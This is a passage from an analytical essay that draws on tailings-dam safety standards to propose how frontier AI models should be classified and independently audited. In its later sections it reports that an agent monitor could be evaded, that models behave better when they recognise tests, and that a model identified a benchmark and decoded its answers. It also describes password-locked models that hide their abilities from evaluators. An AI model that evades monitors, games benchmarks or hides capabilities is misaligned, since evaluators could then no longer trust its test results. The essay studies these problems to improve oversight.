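Long relationships also create a record, though for now it mostly contains the reviewer's side. METR publishes its criticisms, but Anthropic doesn't have to answer each one. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. The statement may have been partly a response to METR, but it did not settle whether the July models had already met the threshold.

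OpenAI gave a clearer answer in October. One employee each from METR and the AI safety group Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several ways for an agent to avoid it, and that it did not cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI says it now monitors all such training for its most capable models. A numbered list of recommendations, each with a response and date, would let outsiders follow such corrections without comparing several announcements.

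Editing rights are harder to judge from outside. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review. It asked only for small changes, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that none of their conclusions changed. But a veto can affect what the public believes even if the company rarely uses it, since readers see only the published reviews. The reviewers expected different terms in future, after Anthropic announced a new policy on access for independent evaluators. A reasonable minimum would be to announce every review publicly when it begins, so that people could ask about any that never appeared.

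### Evidence that only the reviewer may see

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its November conclusions. It said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This is a serious reason, because if some uses of AI speed up research far more than others, publishing the details would help every developer adopt them, including those with weaker safeguards, and so increase the risk METR was trying to measure.

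Mining offers little help with this problem. An operator may want to keep costs or ore reserves secret, but publishing one dam's drawings does not make another dam more dangerous. A full account of how a model helped someone design a pathogen could do direct harm. Some redaction will always be necessary in AI, and a developer that had to publish everything it showed a reviewer would show the reviewer less. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepted them as a condition of having it at all.

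METR's earlier experience also gives some support to Anthropic. When METR (2025) reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked, though it acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer trying to game the review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, however, states that the February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence and that METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

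The usual reply to worries about redaction is that the reviewer has seen everything important and can tell the public what it means. The discovery about the August report shows that this can work. METR also negotiated better terms than many reviewers have. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Vale's panel left no comparable record, and a reader of Vale's defence could not have guessed how little the panel had examined.

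But the reply is strongest when the hidden evidence is clear, and here it often was not. METR reported that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. A second expert might reach a different conclusion from such ambiguous evidence. For example, the redactions covered the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check what may be the assessment's most important forecast, METR's finding that there is no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the next year.

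Anthropic's reason for the redactions matches its commercial interest. Publishing a redacted paragraph might both help a reckless competitor and erase Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside the company can tell which concern mattered more. METR saw the redacted paragraphs, but it also wants Anthropic to invite it to do future reviews.

A counterpart to the dam safety review could help with both problems. An organisation that took no part in the first assessment would read the unredacted version and the evidence behind it, then say publicly whether it agreed with the conclusions and the redactions. The reviewer could be a government institute or an evaluator that had never worked with the developer. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should see the full assessment. This would provide some democratic oversight, but a congressional committee is not well equipped to reanalyse training data.

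Each extra reader is another possible source of leaks. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believed the attackers had reached nothing sensitive. A second reviewer working on the developer's premises would add less risk than one that took copies away. Redactions could also expire. A research method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year, whereas a dam's weak foundation stays relevant for as long as the dam stands. Once the method is widely known, the developer could release the evidence for others to examine.

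## Consequence classes

Few people can properly review a tailings dam, and probably fewer can properly review a frontier model. The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* rations expert attention by giving each dam a consequence class, which rates the harm its failure would cause. Dams in higher classes get more outside review and must withstand larger floods and stronger earthquakes.

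A dam's consequence class depends on the harm a failure would cause, not on how likely a failure is. A well-built dam and a crumbling one above the same town therefore belong in the same class. This avoids a circular argument, because the class is used to decide how closely to examine a dam. Nobody can estimate a dam's chance of failing without first examining it closely, but counting the people who live below it is much easier.

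### From Low to Extreme

The standard has five classes, each with its own design flood and an equally rare design earthquake. A dam must withstand both while the mine is operating.

| Class | People at risk | Potential deaths | Economic loss | Yearly chance of the design flood | Chance of a larger flood within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | None expected | Under $1 million | 1 in 200 | 14% |
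| Significant | 1–10 | Unspecified | Under $10 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3% |
| High | 10–100 | 1–10 | Under $100 million | 1 in 2,475 | 1.2% |
| Very High | 100–1,000 | 10–100 | Under $1 billion | 1 in 5,000 | 0.6% |
| Extreme | Over 1,000 | Over 100 | Over $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | 0.3% |

The 30-year figures follow from the yearly ones. If a flood above the design level has a chance *p* of arriving in any one year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is

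1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a Very High dam over 30 years, this is 1 − (1 − 1/5,000)³⁰, or about 0.6%. The chance of exceeding either the design flood or the design earthquake is roughly twice that. A dam may survive a load greater than it was designed for.

Two further criteria cover the environment and community life. For example, a dam is rated Very High on the environment if its failure would badly damage critical habitat and restoration would take 5 to 20 years, and Extreme if restoration would take longer or be impossible. The operator rates the dam on every criterion, and the highest rating becomes its class.

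This rule matters because dam failures cause different kinds of harm. Brumadinho would be Extreme on deaths alone. Fundão's 19 deaths would make it only Very High, but the damage to the Doce river would probably make it Extreme. Mount Polley killed nobody, so an average across the criteria would have understated its severity, as it would have Fundão's.

### What the class triggers

From High upwards, the operator must estimate how fast and how deep the mud would flow if the dam failed and when it would arrive, and must have senior reviewers examine its management system at least every three years. The biggest increase in duties comes between High and Very High. From Very High upwards, the operator must appoint an independent review board and commission a dam safety review at least every five years. For lower classes, the interval is ten years, and a single reviewer can replace the board.

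Every dam at a permanently closed mine must withstand the 1-in-10,000-year flood, whatever its class, because it will stand for centuries with little maintenance. Over 1,000 years, a dam built for a 1-in-200-year flood would almost certainly meet a larger one, while a dam built for the 1-in-10,000-year flood would have about a 10% chance of doing so.

A dam's safety depends on more than the flood and earthquake it is designed to withstand, and those design criteria were perhaps not what most needed improving. The dams at Brumadinho and Mount Polley failed without an extraordinary flood or earthquake. A higher consequence class would have helped them mainly by bringing in more reviewers.

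### Sixty people and a highway

Suppose 60 people live below a dam, and its failure would cause $300 million of damage, mostly to a factory and a highway. The number of people would make the dam High, but the damage puts it in the Very High class, which covers losses from $100 million to $1 billion. The higher class applies, so the dam needs a review board and twice as many safety reviews as a High dam, and it must be designed for a flood with a yearly chance of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 2,475. If the operator overlooked the factory and highway, the dam would be classed as High and these stricter requirements would not apply.

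Suppose a town grows in the valley until more than 1,000 people live below the dam. The dam's class becomes Extreme even though the dam itself has not changed. The operator must recheck the class at least every five years, or sooner after a material change. Once a safety review establishes the new class, the operator has three years to finish upgrading the dam. If nobody treats the new houses as a material change, the residents could live below an under-designed dam for eight years.

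The chance of a flood above the old design level in those eight years is only about 0.16%, so the delay is probably acceptable for mining. But an AI developer can put a model into a product with millions of users in an afternoon, the equivalent of building the town overnight, so such a timetable would not work for AI.

### Building for Extreme

Upgrading a dam is difficult if houses or a processing plant already occupy the ground that a wider wall would need. The standard therefore requires the operator of a new dam to prepare preliminary designs for its current class and for higher classes, including Extreme. The operator can then either build for Extreme at once or build for the current class and show, throughout the dam's life, that an upgrade to Extreme remains feasible. The accountable executive makes this choice and must document it.

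An earlier draft made Extreme the default class. Bjelkevik (2020), a Swedish specialist who commented on the draft, objected that there were not enough engineers of record and reviewers in the world for all the dams the standard would cover. Treating every dam as Extreme would take up their time with dams that could do little damage. The final text has no default, and its requirement to keep an upgrade feasible preserves some of the draft's caution with far fewer experts.

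The campaign group MiningWatch Canada objects that the strictest design levels apply only where a failure could kill 100 people or more, and argues that they should apply wherever anyone could die. This slightly overstates the gap, since a dam can also be classed as Extreme because of the environmental damage or financial cost of a failure. But a dam that could kill five people may still be classed only as High, which makes it four times as likely as an Extreme dam to face a flood larger than it was designed for. That is hard to explain to those five people. The argument for the classes is that money and experts are limited and save more lives elsewhere.

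The operators' association, ICMM (2020), wanted the standard to use the classification of the International Commission on Large Dams instead. The standard keeps its own table of classes but allows operators to adopt design levels from reputable national dam associations if the accountable executive approves. This is a reasonable concession to countries with established rules, but it also lets the operator's own executive choose between two sets of design levels.

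### Small dams with people below them

To exclude trivial cases, the standard normally covers a dam only if it is more than 2.5 metres high or holds more than 30,000 cubic metres of water and solids, about as much as twelve Olympic swimming pools. It makes an exception for dams classed High or above, which it covers whatever their size, because a small dam can still kill people. Most AI laws have no such exception.

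### Who decides the class

The operator classifies its own dam. An independent reviewer should check the classification, but the class also determines who that reviewer is. An operator that chooses High instead of Very High avoids the requirement for a review board, whose members are best placed to recognize that the dam is Very High.

Disclosure gives some protection against this. The operator must publish the class and a summary of who would be exposed if the dam failed, so a resident with a map can count the houses in the valley and complain if the summary looks wrong.

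A dam's class also reflects only the harm a failure would cause, so it is easily mistaken for a measure of risk, which also depends on how likely a failure is. Suppose an Extreme dam has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year of failing and killing 500 people, and a High dam has a 1-in-500 chance of failing and killing eight. The expected number of deaths is 0.005 a year for the Extreme dam and 0.016 for the High dam, about three times as many. A company that sends all its best engineers to its Extreme dams could therefore neglect the one most likely to kill somebody. The standard requires separate risk assessments at least every three years partly to prevent this, but people may still rely on the class because it is easier to remember.

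The word "credible" is the vaguest part of the procedure. Operators base the class on credible failure modes, meaning ways of failing that are technically feasible given the dam's materials and layout, however unlikely. An operator with a reassuring factor of safety may be tempted to read "credible" as "likely" and conclude that its tailings could not liquefy. That conclusion shrinks the estimated mudflow and may lower the class. It may also narrow the emergency plan, which covers only credible failures. Even an honest operator can miss a failure mode. The engineers at Mount Polley did not know how weak the clay under the dam was, so they would not have listed a slide along that layer.

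### Computing power as a measure of size

AI laws have mostly sorted models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. California's SB 53 applies to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵.

Size has practical advantages. A developer can estimate how much computing power a training run will use before starting it, but can test the model's abilities only later. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that imperfect measures like computing power are often easier to administer than direct measures of capability, and more predictable for companies.

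But size has become a poor guide to what a model can do. Anthropic disclosed on 4 December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting the later stages of training, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). In a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" leaves room for the largest models, Fable and Mythos, to have exceeded the threshold. That seems quite possible, and it would mean that the law still covers Anthropic's strongest models but misses many that are nearly as capable.

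Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, drew the same conclusion about regulation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that the 10²⁶ threshold alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, outside the rules. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10²⁵ since June. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic deserves some credit for proposing it anyway, although it would also cover smaller developers who can less easily afford to comply.

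Lowering the threshold is mostly a temporary fix. Suppose developers need only a third as much computing power each year to reach the same level of capability. A level that takes 10²⁶ operations to reach today would then take 10²⁵ in just over two years. Legislators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and each reduction would cover more harmless models.

Other measures of training have similar problems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers limit their own work using pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied that this measure does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital, three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on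 Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might create other safety problems.

The mining standard's treatment of small dams is a better template for legislation. A law could exempt trivial cases by setting a low computing threshold, but still cover any model below it that shows a sufficiently dangerous capability. Brundage and colleagues suggest something similar for specialised systems, which may be dangerous in one field, such as biology, but do badly on general tests. They propose several thresholds, and meeting any one of them would bring a system under review. This is essentially the rule for dams, where the highest rating determines the class.

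Somebody has to test the small models to find out which are dangerous. An operator can see whether there are houses below a small dam, but no equally easy check exists for a model. A short standard test, perhaps run by a government institute, might catch the obvious cases.

### Anthropic classifies its own models

Developers' own safety policies usually depend on a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the first, CB-1, could give meaningful help to someone with a basic technical background who wants to make a known weapon. A model at the second, CB-2, could do the work of the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons. These thresholds are much closer to consequence classes than a count of operations is, because they describe what could happen if somebody misused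 the model.

Anthropic also decides whether its models have reached these thresholds. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. Part of the evidence came from an exercise in which expert teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Most participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how original its ideas were.

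The time saved had nearly doubled since Opus 5.5, while the plans remained impractical. Anthropic gave more weight to the second fact, and Mowshowitz agreed with its decision. He also asked what higher number would have met the threshold. Without an answer, outsiders can see that the scores are rising but not how close they are to the threshold. An evaluator could fix this by stating a cutoff before the next test, for example that two reports scoring 6 or more for feasibility would count as CB-2. The cutoff would be somewhat arbitrary, as is the boundary between 100 and 101 people at risk in dam classification.

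Anthropic also wrote the thresholds. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for new biological and chemical weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since its previous risk report. Revising a threshold is often sensible, since a developer learns more about the danger as its models improve, but a mine operator cannot rewrite the table of classes between safety reviews.

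The AI-research threshold shows that it can also be difficult to decide what to classify. The threshold concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic does not consider the model to have met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Anthropic's securities filing, dated the next day, states that the company has met it. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, argues that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

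That is correct, but someone who read only the system card would have got the more reassuring answer. Mowshowitz rejected the card's judgement outright because METR had estimated days earlier that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR's contribution to the card did not settle the matter either. METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but it made these observations by 23 September, before finishing its deeper study of the company, and it referred readers to that study for its broader view.

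Each dam has its own class, which works because the hazard comes from that dam. But the speed of a company's research depends on all its models, including unreleased ones, and on its staff and computers. Each model could fall just short of the threshold while the company as a whole passed it. Developers therefore need a class for each model and another for the company, and the higher of the two should determine how much review they get.

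### Four depths of outside review

Consequence classes are useful only if requirements follow from them. Brundage and colleagues, who include staff from METR and several other AI evaluators, describe four "AI Assurance Levels" that could serve as those requirements. The levels measure how much confidence an audit can justify, whether it finds a developer's safeguards excellent or terrible.

| Level | Time and access | What auditors can find | What they may miss | Rough cost |
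|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks; several versions of the model and a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Gaps between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; internal documents, samples of logs, interviews across the company | Carelessness; selective use of favourable results | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
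| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception by a determined company | Entirely new methods of evasion; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |

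Brundage and colleagues stress that the costs are very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-1 was achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by the middle of the year. With enough investment, AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year.

METR's ten-day evaluation of Mythos 5.1 fits AAL-1 well. Its eleven-week study of Anthropic's research came close to AAL-2, but only on one question. Vale's panel, which spent a few hours listening to presentations chosen by Vale's staff, would have struggled to reach AAL-1.

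At Brumadinho, AAL-2 auditors, who assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, might have missed the seepage that Vale kept from the regulator, unless their sample happened to include that fortnight. AAL-3 auditors could have demanded every inspection form, but even AAL-3 depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent. If CGU was right that TÜV SÜD knew the dam should have failed its review, giving the same firm more access would not have made its declaration more truthful.

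### Which harm calls for which level

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest that "most advanced" could mean, for example, any company that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They deliberately leave open which level each risk should require.

The harm a model could do would be a better guide to the level of audit it needs than competitive position, though competitive position is a reasonable proxy for danger. AAL-1 seems enough for a model that, with its safeguards removed, would add little to what people can already do with older, freely available models. A model at Anthropic's CB-1 threshold should get AAL-2, because its safety depends heavily on filters and account checks, and an auditor at AAL-1 would mostly have to trust the developer's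 description of them.

AAL-3 would suit a model at CB-2, or a company that has met Anthropic's threshold for AI research. In either case, a mistake could be catastrophic, and the developer would have strong commercial reasons to play down the problem. AAL-4 makes most sense for agreements between rival governments, where each side must assume the other may cheat.

By this reasoning, Anthropic already needs a level of review that nobody can yet provide. The mining standard offers a partial answer. An operator that cannot upgrade an old dam to the level its class requires must take other measures to reduce both the chance and the consequences of a failure as far as is reasonably practicable. A developer in the same position could commission an AAL-2 review, limit who may use its strongest models and for what, and give auditors more of the access that AAL-3 would need. The danger is that this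 temporary arrangement becomes permanent, as the slopes at Mount Polley did.

Bjelkevik's objection applies even more strongly to AI. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the specialist organisations testing frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff between them. A large developer with four releases in seven weeks could easily pay the $1.2 million to $2.4 million for an AAL-1 review of each. But the same specialists could not give every release months of attention, so it matters a great deal which ones get it.

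### A model without a valley

Engineers assign a dam's consequence class by mapping where the tailings would flow if it failed and counting the people in their path. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everyone a failure might affect, because students, hospitals and criminals may all use the same model.

One possible reply is to classify each release instead of the underlying model. A developer can release one model under two sets of access rules, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos 5.2, and those rules determine at least part of what a failure could harm.

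A dam's class assumes that the wall has failed, so a model's class should assume that its safeguards have failed. Without its filters, Fable would give everyone the abilities that Anthropic now reserves for vetted organisations. Fable would then belong in a higher class than Mythos, even though Fable is the more restricted product. More people depend on Fable's filters, just as more people may live below a stronger dam. But a thief who stole the model's weights could use either version without Anthropic's permission, so for theft the two belong in the same class.

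Another reply is that assigning a class does not require an exact estimate of harm. In most bands of the mining table, the upper limit is ten times the lower one, so an engineer who is unsure whether a failure would endanger 200 people or 600 can still confidently rate the dam Very High. An evaluator could take a few severe scenarios, such as an attack on a hospital network or the release of a known pathogen, and estimate the harm from each about as accurately.

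Estimates for AI will often be much less certain than this. The plausible harm from a pathogen may range from a few deaths to millions, and evaluators disagree about how much a model would contribute. If they always choose the highest plausible figure, nearly every frontier model will be classed as Extreme, and the classes won't help anyone decide which model to examine first. The top class in the mining scale also covers everything above 100 deaths, so Brumadinho is in the same class as a disaster that kills a thousand times as many people. An AI scale would need extra classes at the top.

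Whether tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous capability is a separate problem, but it also affects classification. Unlike the people living below a dam, a dangerous capability can go unseen, and a model can end up in too low a class because nobody has managed to elicit it.

The rule about building for Extreme may be the most useful answer to this uncertainty. A developer could release a model under the safeguards its current class requires if it first showed that it could move quickly to stricter ones. It would need to be able to tighten the filters, cut off particular uses or withdraw the model, and it should rehearse these steps. The deadline would have to be hours or days instead of three years.

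A developer that publishes its model's weights cannot make this promise. Under the mining rule, it would have to meet the requirements for the Extreme class before release.

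## Failures without warning and what a reviewer can measure

A safety review can catch a failing dam only if the dam looks different from a sound one while there is still time to act. A drone filmed the Brumadinho dam seven days before it collapsed, and Robertson and colleagues found no sign of distress in the high-quality footage.

Engineers call this kind of failure brittle because the ground holds firm and then loses most of its strength at once. Ductile ground bulges and cracks as it nears its limit but still carries most of its load, so people have time to notice.

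### From slow creep to sudden collapse

The tailings at Brumadinho were loose. Roughly half their volume was space between the grains, and below the water level that space was full of water. They were also unusually heavy because more than half the material was iron. Iron oxide bonds between the grains stiffened the tailings and let a steep slope stand without the cracks and bulges that would normally have appeared.

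Vale stopped adding tailings in July 2016, but by January 2019 the average water level had fallen only about 1.4 metres in the upper part of the dam and half a metre in the lower part. About half of the rain soaked into the dam, which helped keep the level high.

Meanwhile the dam was slowly deforming under its own weight. In the panel's laboratory tests, loose samples kept deforming under a constant load, a process engineers call creep. In two other tests, samples of fine and coarse tailings failed after shortening by only 0.3% and 0.8%, or three and eight millimetres per metre, and lost at least 98% of their peak strength.

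Heavy rain late in 2018 weakened the tailings a little more. Above the water level, suction helps hold damp tailings together, as it does in a sandcastle, and soaking the tailings weakens that suction. The panel blamed creep and rain together because, in its computer simulations, creep alone could bring down the dam, but the movements closely matched the video only when the effect of the rain was added.

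A slope with a comfortable average margin can still collapse all at once. As a simplified example, suppose ten props hold up a roof, and each carries 10 tonnes but can take 15, so the factor of safety is 1.5. If the props are ductile, an overloaded one bends but keeps carrying 15 tonnes, and people underneath see the roof sag. If they are brittle and four snap, the other six must each carry almost 17 tonnes, so they snap too. Fewer breakages would be enough if most of a broken prop's load went to its neighbours, as tends to happen in the ground.

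The panel ruled out earthquakes and blasting as the trigger because seismographs had recorded neither before the collapse. It also cleared a crew that was drilling a hole about 80 metres deep in the dam that day. This second finding is less secure because the panel had selected computer models in which two earlier drilling operations caused no collapse, as had happened in reality. It is unsurprising that a third operation caused none in those models either. In 2021, a study for Brazilian prosecutors by CIMNE, an engineering research centre in Barcelona, concluded that the drilling probably was the trigger. Vale had commissioned the panel, although none of the panel's members had previously worked for the company.

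Both studies found that the tailings liquefied. Specialists with years of data and a film of the collapse still disagree about what triggered it, so a reviewer could not have been expected to identify the trigger in advance.

### What the instruments recorded

The dam had plenty of instruments. Robertson and colleagues went through the records and found that none of the devices had detected a precursor.

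| Source | How often | What it showed before the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 14 survey markers on the crest | About once a month | No clear trend |
| Six working inclinometers, which measure movement inside the dam | Two about every two months; four new ones only once | No significant movement |
| Radar on the ground | Every three minutes from March 2018 | Large false movements caused by plants and moisture; could not detect slow, small ones |
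| Piezometers, which measure water pressure | Mostly monthly; some every five minutes from 10 January 2019 | Water levels steady or slowly falling |
| Satellite radar | Analysed after the collapse | Movement of up to 36 millimetres a year, mostly downwards |

The satellite data came closest to a warning, but an old dam can move that much through ordinary settling. Anyone who had seen the data in December 2018 would have had little reason to evacuate the canteen.

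A nearby seismograph also picked up faint vibrations 28 seconds before the first visible movement, probably from tailings that were already losing strength inside the dam. An alarm connected to the seismograph would have given people less than half a minute of warning. It might also have sounded on the day of the drilling accident in June 2018, when the vibrations were about as strong but the dam did not fail.

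### When watching is enough

When the ground is uncertain, engineers often use the observational method, which Ralph Peck described in a 1969 paper. Before construction, they list every unfavourable condition their instruments might reveal and decide how to respond to each. They then monitor the instruments as they build and make corrections when needed. For example, they might expect the water to stay 20 metres below the crest, and agree in advance to stop adding tailings if it rises to 15 metres below and to build a supporting bank if it reaches 12. This is usually cheaper than designing for the worst possible ground, and much safer than designing for average ground with no plan for anything worse.

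The method depends on a simple condition:

warning time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

The visible warning at Brumadinho lasted a few seconds. Surveyors checked the crest about once a month, and TÜV SÜD's Makoto Namba expected that raising the dam's factor of safety would take at least two or three years.

The *Global Industry Standard on Tailings Management* therefore reserves the observational method for failure modes that are not brittle (Requirement 7.2). For brittle ones, it calls for conservative design criteria "independent of trigger mechanisms" (Requirement 4.6). The operator must still monitor the dam but cannot rely on monitoring to catch a brittle failure in time.

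One way to apply this rule is to assume that something will set off the loss of strength, then check whether the dam would still stand. Suppose a slope has a factor of safety of 1.5 and its strength is spread evenly along the surface where it might slide. If half of that surface lost 98% of its strength, the factor would fall to about 0.77, and the slope would fail the check however unlikely an earthquake is. The rule's weakness is that it does not define "conservative", so designers keep some of the discretion that TÜV SÜD's engineers used to arrive at 1.05.

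### Water above the dam

Even when a failure gives warning, people may miss it because they have stopped trusting their instruments. In the second half of 2018, Vale fitted electronic sensors to about half of the dam's piezometers. Some of these sensors showed emergency levels in December and January. Artur Ribeiro, who was responsible for reading the monitoring data, told CGU that many of the figures were physically impossible. Some corresponded to a column of water minus 13 metres high. Others put the water above the top of the instrument, which would have meant a lake above the dam.

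The figures made sense when Ribeiro moved them back three columns, so he thought someone had skipped those columns when entering the data in a spreadsheet. Two technical reports, one by a private institute and one by the federal police, attributed the readings to electronic errors in the equipment. CGU accepted that the emergency was not real, but concluded that Vale should have told the regulator because the readings had stayed wrong for more than a month.

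Correct readings would probably not have saved anyone, because the water in the dam was not rising. But faulty readings can hide a real problem from a reviewer. During that month, Vale's staff could easily have blamed a real rise in pressure on the same fault, and people who have seen many impossible alarms are slower to believe a plausible one. Bad records can also suggest a change where there was none. Reports of seepage at the dam became more frequent in 2018, but Robertson and colleagues thought this was probably because Vale had changed its reporting practices.

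Errors like these are harder to spot in tests of AI models, because hardly any score is physically impossible. If a fault in the test software stops a model from using its tools, the model fails its tasks and looks less capable, so in a test for dangerous abilities it looks safer. A reviewer can guard against this by giving the same test to an older model whose abilities are known. If a much more capable model scores lower than the older one, the reviewer should first suspect a fault in the test.

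### Good reputations and weak engineering

Norbert Morgenstern, who led the investigation at Fundão, had already argued in a 2018 lecture, *Geotechnical Risk, Regulation, and Public Policy*, that the problem went beyond one careless company. He pointed out that recent failures had happened in technically advanced regions with established regulators, at dams operated by mature mining companies and designed by recognised consultants. He found every official response inadequate, largely because none sufficiently acknowledged the widespread evidence of weak engineering.

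His examples go back well before Fundão. A federal inspector had declared the Buffalo Creek coal-waste dam in West Virginia "satisfactory" before it failed in 1972 and killed 125 people. The US Bureau of Reclamation, one of the world's leading dam builders, designed and built the Teton Dam in Idaho, which failed in 1976 while the reservoir was filling for the first time.

These cases show that a reviewer must check a dam's design even when the designer has a strong reputation, though they do not show that famous organisations build worse dams than obscure ones. Reviewers of frontier AI models need to do the same checking, because the leading developers employ many of the best people in the field and often nobody else has examined their evidence.

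Morgenstern also describes a success in Hong Kong. After a fatal landslide in 1976, the government set up an office to check the designs of new slopes and strengthen old ones. Landslide deaths fell sharply within a decade and have since almost disappeared, even though the population has more than tripled since 1948. The office also issued landslide warnings and educated the public, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from checking designs.

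### Counting failures without a margin

AI evaluators have no agreed equivalent of the factor of safety. They mostly try to make a model do something dangerous and count how often they succeed.

A count of zero proves less than it seems to. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* independent attempts is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a model misbehaves at rate *p*, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in *n* independent attempts drops to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. After a thousand attempts without misbehavior, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.3%. At a rate just under that, a model that handles ten million requests a day could still misbehave almost 30,000 times a day.

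For the most critical systems, such as flight controls, engineers aim for failure rates as low as one in a billion per hour, according to *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024). Demonstrating this by testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A developer can run many copies of a model at once, but even 10,000 copies would need about 34 years. Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in safety-critical systems and describe themselves as outsiders to AI, conclude that everyday methods do not scale up to this level, so engineers have to build and justify the system differently.

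The calculation also holds only if the evaluator has tried hard enough to bring out the dangerous behaviour. In 2024, a team led by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research trained models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models seemed to lack the ability, but further training on a few good examples often restored it. An evaluator who had only asked questions would have wrongly reported that the ability was absent.

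### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a dam, an AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being inspected. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated audit. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with suspecting a test, the model misbehaved somewhat more often.

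By February 2026, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had declined to give a formal assessment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. It had found no flagrant misbehaviour, but the model mentioned so often that it was being tested that Apollo thought its results would be weak evidence of how the model behaved elsewhere. A good signer should do the same when the evidence is inadequate.

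Anthropic described another case in March 2026, involving BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. On only two of the questions, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for a long time without success, began to suspect that it was taking a test, and worked out which one without being told. This led it to find the encrypted answers and decode them, which nobody had forbidden it to do.

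Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises a share *r* of them. Then

observed rate of misbehaviour = (1 − r) × true rate

If a model recognises 90% of tests and never fails those, a true failure rate of 1% will appear as 0.1%, and running more tests of the same kind does not correct the error. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic or look for signs of recognition in the model's internal activity. But they cannot easily estimate the share of tests it recognises, because it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

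### A trial with 153 novices

Evaluators can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring what people achieve with a model's help. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). In a preregistered trial between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a laboratory with either AI models or only the internet. The participants attempted five tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

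Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group completed the core set of tasks. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. For example, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the internet group. None of these differences was statistically significant. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, success on a typical task was an estimated 1.4 times as likely with AI, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times.

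The trial is much better evidence than a quiz about biology, because it tested whether people could do the work. It gives good reason to doubt that mid-2025 models could turn most novices into competent virologists in a few weeks. But only four or five people in each group finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with AI nearly doubling the completion rate. The trial also did not test what a trained biologist could do with the same help.

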